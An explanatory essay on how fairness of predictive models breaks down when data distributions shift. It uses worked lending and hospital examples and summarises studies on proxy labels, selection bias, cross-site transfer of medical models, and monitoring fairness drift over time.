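If group A hasn't changed, the lender seems to favour reliable borrowers in B under the first version of the shift and to neglect them under the second. In both versions, the lender applies the same rule to the same bands, and more of its loans to B default. The direction of the equal opportunity gap depends only on which bands the missing cause affects most.

Reweighting the old records wouldn't help. Each band has the same share at both branches, so every weight is 1, and the lender would estimate a true positive rate of 0.533 and a precision of 0.80 for B.

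P(Y|X,Z) averages over job status, and it has changed only because the mix of job statuses has changed. Nobody with a given band, group and job status has become less likely to repay. Reddy and colleagues give a real example of an unrecorded cause. US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so two households with the same recorded attributes can have different chances of receiving them.

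### Labels that measure something else

A hospital wants to offer extra care to sick patients, but its records contain costs, not sickness, so it trains a model to predict high costs. In group A, every sick patient has high costs, but in group B, half of the sick patients have low costs because they have trouble getting treatment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, high costs | 100, of whom the model flags 80 | 50, of whom the model flags 40 |
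| Sick, low costs | 0 | 50, of whom the model flags 10 |
| Healthy, low costs | 200, of whom the model flags 20 | 200, of whom the model flags 15 |
| True positive rate, judged by costs | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, judged by costs | 10% | 10% |
| True positive rate, judged by sickness | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate, judged by sickness | 10% | 7.5% |

An audit based on costs would find that the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. Yet a sick patient has an 80% chance of extra care in A and a 50% chance in B.

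*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case. US health systems chose patients for extra care using a commercial algorithm that predicted costs. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need. The score nearly satisfied sufficiency for costs but violated it for illness. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Pfohl and colleagues point out that the observed data alone cannot reveal a bias of this kind, so an auditor has to know how the label was produced.

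A change of domain can reveal the problem. Suppose a second hospital gives B the same access to treatment as A, and the model flags the same kinds of patients as before. All 100 sick patients in B now have high costs, so B's true positive rate measured by costs falls from 80% to 50%. An auditor might conclude that the model became unfair at the second hospital, but it was equally unfair to sick patients at the first.

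Label errors do less harm to some metrics if they are random among people with the same true label. Suppose the lender's first branch loses half of B's repayment records at random and counts those borrowers as defaulters. The 75 recorded repayers are a random half of the real ones, and 40 of them are in band H, so the true positive rate is still 0.533. But the 225 recorded defaulters now include 75 people who repaid. The recorded false positive rate is 60 out of 225, or 0.267, twice the real one, and the recorded precision is 0.40 instead of 0.80. In the hospital example, the true positive rate was wrong because the missing patients were not a random sample of the sick, since the model flagged them less often.

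Even a correctly recorded label can depend on an arbitrary choice. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult dataset to its source, a 1994 US census survey, and reconstructed it with people's actual incomes. They found that the usual cut-off of $50,000 was higher than the incomes of 76% of the whole population, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A logistic regression is more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%), largely because a higher share of those groups is below the cut-off. Moving the cut-off substantially changed both the size of the fairness gaps and the amount of accuracy lost to a fairness correction. The loss was much larger near $25,000 than near $50,000.

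### Records that leave people out

A lender sees repayment only from people who got loans. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied classifiers that are made fair on such records and then applied to all applicants.

Suppose both groups have 100 applicants per band and the usual repayment chances. In the past the lender approved everyone in A but rejected B's applicants in band L, so the records contain 150 repayers from A and only 130 from B. If the new rule accepts band H, its true positive rate on the records is 80/150 = 0.533 in A and 80/130 = 0.615 in B, so the rule seems to favour B. To equalize the rates, the lender rejects a random 13 of B's 100 applicants in band H. Among all applicants, both groups had a true positive rate of 0.533 before this correction, which lowers B's rate to 0.46.

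Kallus and Zhou call the gap that remains after such a correction residual unfairness. It equals the change in A's true positive rate from the records to the full population, minus the change in B's. In the example, A's rate doesn't change and B's falls by 0.07, so the gap is 0.07. They prove that the correction disadvantages B if past decisions gave A's reliable members more benefit of the doubt. In the strict version of this condition, reliable people from A have lower scores in the records than in the population, and reliable people from B have higher ones. Any sensible lender prefers high scores in both groups, so they also prove the result under a weaker condition, which requires only that past screening was harsher on B over the relevant range of thresholds.

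In a loan simulation, one group had fewer bank accounts and more late payments on average, and past approvals favoured people who were likely to repay. Classifiers that equalized the groups' true positive rates on past loans, at any level from 0.58 to 0.95, disadvantaged this group when applied to all applicants.

Strictly, this is a covariate shift created by past decisions, not a failure of stable labelling. Past approvals in the simulation depended only on features and group, so P(Y|X,Z) is the same among borrowers as among applicants. The lender can correct for the shift by reweighting if the records cover every kind of applicant. Reweighting fails in the worked example because the records contain nobody from B in band L.

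Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's stop-and-frisk records, which cover people whom police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They trained a model to predict who was innocent, corrected it to be fair among the people stopped, and then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The table gives the share of innocent people the corrected model would target.

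| Group | Equal opportunity: people stopped | Equal opportunity: whole city | Equalized odds: people stopped | Equalized odds: whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

The figures for the city are estimates that depend on two assumptions. The first is that, within each race and precinct, the recorded reasons for suspicion are as common in the general population as among people police stopped. The second is that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to carry a weapon whether or not police stopped them. Both assumptions are doubtful, since officers presumably stop people partly because of things they see but don't write down. The pattern still helps show how precinct and race alone can make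 a correction go wrong.

Selection changes P(Y|X,Z) when it depends on the outcome. Kallus and Zhou give the example of loan applicants who borrow elsewhere, when their access to other lenders is related to their creditworthiness. In 2025, Pfohl and colleagues worked out which kinds of selection break which fairness conditions for the optimal score based on features and group. The last column of the table adds what Bayes' rule implies for the error rates of a fixed classifier.

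| What selection into the records depends on | Sufficiency in the full population | Calibration in the full population | Error rates measured on the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | yes | yes | correct |
| Features, with or without group | yes | yes | may be wrong |
| Outcome | yes | no | correct |
| Outcome and group | no | no | correct |
| Outcome and features | no | no | may be wrong |

One of their simulations shows the difference between the third and fourth rows. When the records included 80% of positives and 40% of negatives from both groups, a person with a true chance of 0.5 would get a score of 0.67 in either group. The score is too high, but it means the same thing in both. In another version, the records included 50% of positives from one group and 25% from the other, along with 80% of negatives from both. Two people with a true chance of 0.5, one from each group, would then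 get scores of 0.38 and 0.24, so a single threshold could treat them differently.

The error rates stay correct in both versions, because selection on outcome and group doesn't change P(X|Y,Z). An auditor who knows that the records are missing some defaulters at random can therefore trust the measured equalized odds gap but not the scores. If applicants are missing because of their features, the scores are reliable but the measured gap may be wrong.

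Pfohl and colleagues also find that label-conditional independence is still guaranteed under selection only when groups share P(X|Y), the model ignores group, and selection doesn't depend on group. The last requirement is stricter than necessary, because when groups share P(X|Y), any model that ignores group satisfies label-conditional independence, whichever records it learned from.

### Decisions that change the outcome

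Organisations usually predict an outcome to influence it. A hospital that predicts complications treats the patients at risk, which prevents some of the complications. Mishler and Dalmasso show that intervening in this way can by itself make a fair predictor unfair, even if it is used on exactly the population it was trained on.

For a given person, let π be the chance of receiving some intervention, μ1 the chance of a positive outcome with it, and μ0 the chance without it. The person's overall chance is

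(1 − π) · μ0 + π · μ1

Introducing a predictor changes π because decision makers respond to its output. P(Y|X,Z) then changes even though μ0 and μ1 stay the same.

In their example, the intervention is a loan and the outcome is becoming a homeowner. High-income applicants make up 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Without a loan, 30% of low-income and 80% of high-income applicants become homeowners, and a loan multiplies the odds of homeownership by ten. Lenders initially approve 30% of low-income and 80% of high-income applicants in both groups. A predictor that uses only income predicts that high-income applicants will become homeowners and low-income applicants will not. At first, its negative predictions are right 55% of the time in both groups.

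Lenders then approve more of the poorer group's applicants with negative predictions, perhaps as a form of affirmative action. If these applicants' approval rate rises from 30% to 80%, the share who become homeowners rises from 45% to 71%. The negative predictions are now right for only 29% of them, compared with 55% in the other group. The audit shows a new disparity because more people in the disadvantaged group got a home.

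A second predictor makes a positive prediction for a random 31% of people, so it satisfies equalized odds. If lenders then approve everyone in the poorer group who gets a positive prediction, those people become homeowners more often, and the predictions become correlated with homeownership in that group. The group's false positive rate falls from 0.31 to 0.14 and its false negative rate from 0.69 to 0.65. The other group's rates don't change, so equalized odds no longer holds. In both examples, the disparity grows with the predictor's influence on decisions.

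Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by counterfactual outcomes, such as whether a patient would have complications without treatment. Decisions don't affect μ0, so a predictor that satisfies equalized odds for the untreated outcome still does after deployment if the population doesn't change. This kind of fairness is hard to measure because we observe each person's outcome either with treatment or without it, and estimating the other outcome usually requires a record of everything that influenced both the decision and the result. An unrecorded cause, like the job in the earlier example, would bias the estimate.

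### Moving fair models between states and years

Ding and colleagues used the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, to build a resource for testing what happens in practice. It has five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance, each with separate data for all 50 states and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018.

"Retiring Adult" (2021) trained decision-tree models to predict incomes above $50,000 in one state and tested them in the other 49. It also tested versions with thresholds adjusted to satisfy demographic parity by race in the training state. Accuracy and the parity gap both varied widely between test states, and either could rise or fall. Models that satisfied parity in the training state often failed to satisfy it in other states.

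Time made less difference. Models trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, but their gaps in parity and equality of opportunity hardly changed, with or without a fairness correction. Chen and colleagues found less stability within a single state over the same years, so a gap that is steady nationally can still change locally.

The parity results aren't evidence about P(Y|X,Z), because labels don't affect a fixed model's parity gap. If the gap changes between states, the features within groups must differ, and a constant gap over time doesn't show that labelling stayed the same. The loss of accuracy suggests that labelling may have changed as wages rose. The equality of opportunity results are more reassuring because true positive rates do depend on labelling, so any change in labelling was either small or moved both groups' rates by similar amounts.

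Adjusting thresholds to achieve parity also affected states differently, reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point in some and by nearly five in others. Training and correcting a separate model for each state gave a national accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for a single national model. Both approaches almost eliminated the national parity gap.

### How much of the damage comes from changed labelling?

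In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a model's loss of accuracy in a new domain comes from changes in P(Y|X) and how much from changes in P(X). They compared pairs of real places or periods using WhyShift, their collection of datasets, which includes census tasks like those of Ding and colleagues.

Suppose the lender's error rate is 30% at the first branch and 40% at a new one. The new branch has 60, 120 and 120 applicants in bands L, M and H, and only 60% of band H repay. With the old repayment chances, the new mix of applicants would produce an error rate of 32%. So two percentage points of the increase come from the mix and eight from the changed repayment chance in band H. The researchers used a more careful version of this calculation by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), which makes the comparison on a mix of people common to both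 domains. This avoids guessing how the old chances would apply to people who weren't in the source.

In the 2023 version, 169 pairs of domains had accuracy losses of more than eight percentage points. For 87% of those pairs, a change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss. (In the introduction, the figure for losses primarily due to such a change is 80%.) In August 2025 the researchers published a revision covering eight datasets, 172 pairs of domains, 45 methods and 90,000 method configurations. They again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift, that methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones, and that the choice of basic model, such as boosted trees, made more difference.

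*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result on 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets. It contrasts tables with images, where changes in P(X) dominate. A photograph usually contains everything needed to label it, whereas a table often lacks variables that affect the outcome. By this account, stable labelling is a much better assumption for FEDORA's photographs than for the lender's application forms.

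These findings can be consistent with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that features shifted far more than labels between US states. Chen and colleagues measured how far the distributions moved, while Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell as a result, and Wang and colleagues' 87% figure covers only pairs with large drops in accuracy. A big change in features reduces accuracy only slightly if the model predicts well for every kind of person, but any change in labelling can make a good model wrong. So the assumption of stable labelling could roughly hold for most pairs of states and still fail for the pairs where a model performs badly.

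The 87% also doesn't measure the share of fairness failures caused by changed labelling. When only the mix of B's applicants changed, the lender's true positive rate in B fell but its accuracy there stayed the same, so a study of accuracy losses would have missed the shift. Changes in features therefore probably cause a larger share of equalized odds failures than of accuracy losses, but none of these studies measured this. Most of the census tasks' results are still evidence about P(Y|X,Z) as well as P(Y|X), because race and sex are among the features.

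Research on fair prediction has concentrated on covariate shift rather than on changes in P(Y|X,Z). The overview table in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods. Of these, 18 address covariate shift (in the survey's loose sense) and three address concept shift, which the survey calls the hardest to handle. One of those three, Kallus and Zhou's reweighting method, assumes that P(Y|X,Z) is stable.

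### Can richer features restore stability?

If P(Y|X,Z) changes because a cause of Y is missing from X, the obvious remedy is to record it. Wang and colleagues tried this on one pair of domains. A model trained in California lost 10.3 percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. When they added people's ability to speak English to the features, the loss fell to 2.1 points.

Reddy and colleagues show in a simulation why even an indirect measure of the missing cause can help. The outcome rose with X within every domain, but the missing cause affected both X and the outcome, and its average differed between domains. A regression on the pooled data wrongly estimated that the outcome fell as X rose, and so did invariant risk minimization. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its average, was enough to recover the right direction, and adding a proxy for the missing cause improved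 predictions further. The researchers warn that in fairness applications a model may exploit sensitive or biased information of this kind. English ability, for example, is closely related to national origin.

The lender in the first example would also benefit from recording jobs. It would see that none of B's applicants at the second branch has a steady job. Stable labelling would hold again, so reweighting the old records would give the correct true positive rate of 0.583. Equalized odds would still fail by the same amount, because recording jobs doesn't change who gets a loan or who repays, but the lender would know about the gap before the first loan came due. However, the source and target would overlap less.

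Richer features do less for the other three problems. In the hospital example, adding each patient's distance from a clinic would help the model recognise sick people who have trouble getting treatment. The model would then predict low costs for them and flag even fewer of them. If past approvals depended on a loan officer's impressions, adding the officer's notes would help, because selection would then depend on recorded features. If people are missing from the data because of the outcome, no feature recorded before the outcome is certain to help. When a model changes P(Y|X,Z) by influencing decisions, the feature that would stabilise it is the decision, which has not been made at the time of the prediction. The organisation can only predict what would happen under each possible decision.

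## How has fairness failed to transfer between hospitals, and what would have warned of it?

In 2022 Schrouff and colleagues applied two medical models in new settings and tested which parts of the data had changed. The first model identifies skin conditions from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex, choosing among 26 common conditions and a category for everything else. The researchers trained it on 12,024 adult cases from a service that diagnoses patients remotely at 17 sites in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia and 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

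The table shows how often the correct condition was among the model's top three choices, averaged over ten trained copies.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap | 1.05 points | 12.86 points | 21.3 points |

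An audit in the United States would have found almost no difference between age groups. An audit by sex would also have missed the problem in Colombia, because the gap between men and women was about one point in both countries.

These are gaps in accuracy, which can widen just because older patients at the new site have conditions that are harder to recognise. Accuracy among patients with a single condition, which is the true positive rate for that condition, doesn't depend on the mix of conditions. For seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, the largest gap between age groups was 4 points in the United States and 32 in Australia and New Zealand, although some groups had few cases. A fixed model's true positive rates can't change under stable presentation, so the photographs of patients with the same condition and age must have differed between the sites.

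### Testing one variable at a time

To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues tested each variable in a causal graph for a direct effect of the domain. In their dermatology graph, age and sex (Z) affect both the skin condition (Y) and the photographs (X), and the condition affects the photographs. For each variable, the test has four steps:

1. List the variable's direct causes in the graph.
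2. On part of the data, train a classifier to predict from those causes which domain a case came from.
3. Use the classifier to give more weight to cases of a kind that is rare in their own domain, so that the causes have the same distribution in both.
4. On the rest of the data, compare the variable's weighted average in the two domains, and repeat the comparison on resampled data.

For example, suppose 80% of the source patients are young, 80% of the target patients are old, and eczema affects 20% of the young and 10% of the old in both places. The overall eczema rate is 18% in the source and 12% in the target. Weighting the two age groups equally makes both rates 15%, so the difference came entirely from age. If the weighted rates still differed, the domain would have a direct effect on the label.

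Photographs have too many dimensions to average, so the researchers compared the output of a model trained to predict the condition from the photographs. As a check, they compared random samples of the same data and got false alarms 2% to 8.5% of the time, against an intended rate of 5%. The test also detected a shift they created by removing younger acne patients.

Comparing averages can miss opposite changes in two groups. If eczema rises from 20% to 25% among the young and falls from 10% to 5% among the old, the weighted rate stays at 15% and the test detects nothing. Such changes can open a fairness gap between the groups, so an auditor should also run the comparison within each group.

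The table gives the results for Colombia and for the second case, in intensive care. "Changed" means a statistically significant difference.

| Tested variable | Dermatology, US to Colombia | Intensive care, general to cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Group (Z) | age changed, sex did not | age and sex changed |
| Medical history, given Z | not in the graph | 5 of 30 conditions changed |
| Treatments, given Z and history | not in the graph | changed |
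| Label (Y), given its modelled causes | 3 of 27 categories changed | no significant change (p = 0.18) |
| Features (X), given their modelled causes | changed | no significant change (p = 0.45) |

In dermatology, the domain affected every variable in the graph, so none of the conditions for transferring fairness held. Colombian patients were older than US patients, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among women over 65, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, while actinic keratosis, a condition caused by sun damage, was more common in the Colombian data.

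More varied training data did not solve the problem. Adding the Australian and New Zealand cases to the training set reduced the age gap in Colombia from 11.5 points to 11.4, counting only the model's first choice.

### A correction that failed in cardiac care

The second model predicts which intensive-care patients will stay more than three further days, using records from their first 24 hours. All the patients were at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. The source was 17,641 patients in medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target was 10,442 patients in two cardiac units.

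The move did little obvious harm. Overall accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.7%, and the equalized odds gap did not differ significantly between the two kinds of unit. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both kinds of unit.

The researchers then post-processed the predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. In those units, the equalized odds gap fell almost to zero and the accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same correction raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A similar correction for demographic parity changed the gap in the cardiac units only slightly, from 0.066 to 0.078.

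The correction probably failed because it was fitted to differences that the cardiac units did not share. In the general units, the uncorrected model was 4 points less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for those aged 30 to 44, but in the cardiac units the gap was only 1 point. An adjustment that is the right size for the first population can be much too large for the second, as with the lender's lottery at a branch where group B had caught up.

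Yet the test found no significant change in the label given age, sex, medical history and treatments. One explanation is that this relationship was stable. Medical histories still differed between the units among patients of the same age and sex, and so did treatments among patients with the same history. These differences could change error rates even if labelling stayed the same.

The result is also weak evidence that labelling was stable. A classifier could predict with 87.2% accuracy which kind of unit a patient was in from age, sex, history and treatments. Few patients in one kind of unit therefore had close counterparts in the other, and the comparison relied heavily on those few. If the weighting left the equivalent of 200 comparable patients in each kind of unit, and half of them had long stays, the difference in long-stay rates would have a standard error of 5 percentage points.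 The test would then miss a real change of 8 points more often than not. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the test may have lacked power.

The test also left out the laboratory results and vital signs that the model used, so P(Y|X,Z) for the full set of features could have changed even if the tested relationship had not. The researchers believe that an important cause, the reason for admission, was missing altogether. It differs between cardiac and general units and affects treatments, test results and length of stay. Singh and colleagues' feature-selection method cannot help here because no recorded feature meets its conditions.

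### Chest X-rays at new sites

Two cases are too few to show how often fairness transfers, or which models are safer to move. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied both questions with 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four tasks, four ways of dividing patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and six training methods, with 12 settings and three random starts for each combination. Three tasks were to detect a specific condition, such as an enlarged heart, and the fourth was to recognise an X-ray with no finding. The researchers measured the gap between groups in how often the models missed disease, which is a false negative for the first three tasks and a false positive for the fourth.

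On the Boston data, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults reached 30 points. Methods designed to remove reliance on group membership narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUROC, and did the same for skin and eye images. However, calibration differed more between groups in the fairer X-ray models.

The researchers then tested the X-ray models on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston also had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the fairness gap between age groups in Boston almost perfectly predicted the gap elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients divided by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative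 correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5, so in half of them fairness in Boston was a poor or misleading guide to fairness elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model using only Boston data. They first discarded models whose AUROC was too far below that of the best ordinary model. For each of 42 combinations of new dataset, task and grouping, they measured how far the chosen model's fairness gap exceeded the smallest any model achieved. Choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about group membership gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The best training method was an adversarial one designed to remove group information from the representation.

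This makes sense if some models use signs of age or sex as a stand-in for disease. Such a shortcut depends on how disease correlates with age or sex at one hospital. Disease rates did differ between datasets. An enlarged heart was recorded on 15% of the Boston images, 2.5% of one Maryland dataset and 23% of the Vietnamese one.

The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ for the difference between the two ways of choosing, but a rank test on 42 results per method can't produce a p-value that small. It seems to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages of the same 42 results, which makes the p-value depend on the number of resamples. The 42 results also aren't independent, since they share datasets and models.

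Later results also cast doubt on the link between group information and unfairness. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, adapted a large pretrained X-ray model in several ways. The version built on the model's early layers encoded race most weakly, yet had the largest gaps between groups. They tested only on Boston data, so the finding conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results there but not with those at new sites. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that methods for removing group information have fundamental limits when the test data come from the training distribution, so any advantage of these methods is more likely to appear after the distribution shifts.

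Parikh and colleagues showed that removing all group information has a drawback when disease rates differ between groups. Yang and colleagues succeeded with a milder rule, choosing the model with the least group information from among those that already predicted well.

### Drift within one health system

Fairness can also change over time when a model stays in the same hospitals. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 surgery records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then checked the models every quarter until 2023, on nearly 1.6 million further operations. They also kept an updated version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever calibration got worse for patients as a whole.

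In all three original models, the gaps between men and women in accuracy and specificity (the share of real negatives that a model classifies correctly) grew over the decade. Updating the models brought the gaps back near their starting point for readmission, slowed their growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy and specificity also fell further for Black patients than for White patients. Updating it improved both groups' results but did not close the gap between them.

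The original models and their thresholds did not change, so each group's specificity would have stayed constant if presentation, P(X|Y,Z), had been stable. Specificity fell among both men and women, which is evidence that P(X|Y,Z) changed even though the hospitals and outcome definitions stayed the same.

A fairness gap can narrow because a model gets worse for the group it served better. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, so the difference between them shrank. Updating the model repaired its calibration for men, who made up 91% of the patients, but left a larger gap than not updating it. A team that monitored only the gap would have preferred the model without the update, even though it was less well calibrated for most patients.

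Fairness also depends on which data are used for retraining. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, predicted weeks of severe high blood sugar in 496 children and young people with diabetes. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and retrained the model after each one. Retraining on the latest period alone consistently produced wider gaps in positive predictions and true positive rates than retraining on all past data.

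A random sample of past records, no larger than an average period, did nearly as well as the full set, so a shortage of records alone does not explain the problem. The latest period covered only about 17 to 30 patients on average, many with several weeks of data each, while a random sample of the same size could include many more people.

Retraining can make a model more accurate without benefiting every group equally. In 2025, *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tested a model of prolonged opioid use on US veterans. Retraining raised the model's AUROC, but differences in clinical benefit persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with other severe illnesses and patients who had already used opioids.

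### What a monitoring team can measure

Without labels, a team can track group sizes, features and the demographic parity gap, but not error rates. This would have been enough for a warning in the intensive-care case. The classifier that told the units apart with 87% accuracy needed no length-of-stay data, and its accuracy was a good reason to distrust a correction fitted in the general units. Hospitals are starting to use this kind of signal. *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a system, developed with seven Toronto hospitals, that looks for shifts without labels.

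Statistical significance is a poor warning sign for such systems, because large samples make even trivial changes significant. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between sites by running X-rays through a pretrained network and comparing the resulting representations. Images and disease rates differed significantly between sites for most groups, yet fairness transferred well for some tasks and badly for others. A team needs to know how large a shift is and which group it affects.

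With a small number of labels, a team can test for changes in the label and make a first estimate of error rates. When the outcome is rare, the true positive rate takes far more data to estimate than the false positive rate. Suppose the team checks 1,000 operations in one group, and the model performs like the original pneumonia model, with a true positive rate of 72% and a specificity of 81%. About 20 of the patients will have had pneumonia. The 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 points for the false positive rate but 20 points for the true positive rate. As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, write in their study of audit methods, an equalized odds estimate is limited by the number of positive cases in the smaller group.

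The team should sample men and women separately. Among 1,000 veterans' operations chosen at random, only about 90 would be on women, and perhaps two of those women would have pneumonia. Checking 500 men and 500 women would take the same work and wouldn't bias the rates within either group.

With large labelled datasets, a team can track every metric in every group and see which group accounts for a change. Yang and colleagues did this for a model that moved from California to Boston. Its false positive rate for "no finding", the share of sick patients it declared healthy, rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men. The gap between them grew from almost nothing to 3.2 points, with the higher rate among women. This breakdown identifies the group to investigate, but not the cause.

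A baseline from before deployment makes later changes easier to interpret. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* reports one for CHARTwatch, a hospital model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care. The model's true positive rate was similar across groups, but its specificity was lower among the oldest patients. If the team later finds the same difference, it will know that the difference predated deployment.

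Even a national health system can have too few positive cases for a precise estimate. The veterans' hospitals performed about 40,000 operations a quarter, but fewer than 40 women a quarter died within 30 days. If the model flagged 80% of those deaths, the margin of error on that figure would be about 13 percentage points. Combining several quarters makes the estimate more precise but delays the warning.

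A common compromise is to keep a running total of how far the gap exceeds its usual level and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Roy and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which population they had drawn than on the disease, and a threshold tuned on one population did not work reliably on another. Their data were entirely synthetic, but the result suggests that each hospital should set its own threshold.

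A team that has confirmed a gap can use the labels to correct it. In the same simulations, choosing a new threshold for each group reduced the equalized odds gap in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group's scores improved calibration more but reduced the gap in only 19 runs.

Labels collected after deployment need careful handling because staff may have acted on the predictions. Using one model can also affect another. In a simulation reported by ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicts death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a model for kidney injury had been in use. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that a hospital first run a new model without letting it influence care, so that it doesn't affect the outcomes recorded during that period. Models already in use can still affect those outcomes.
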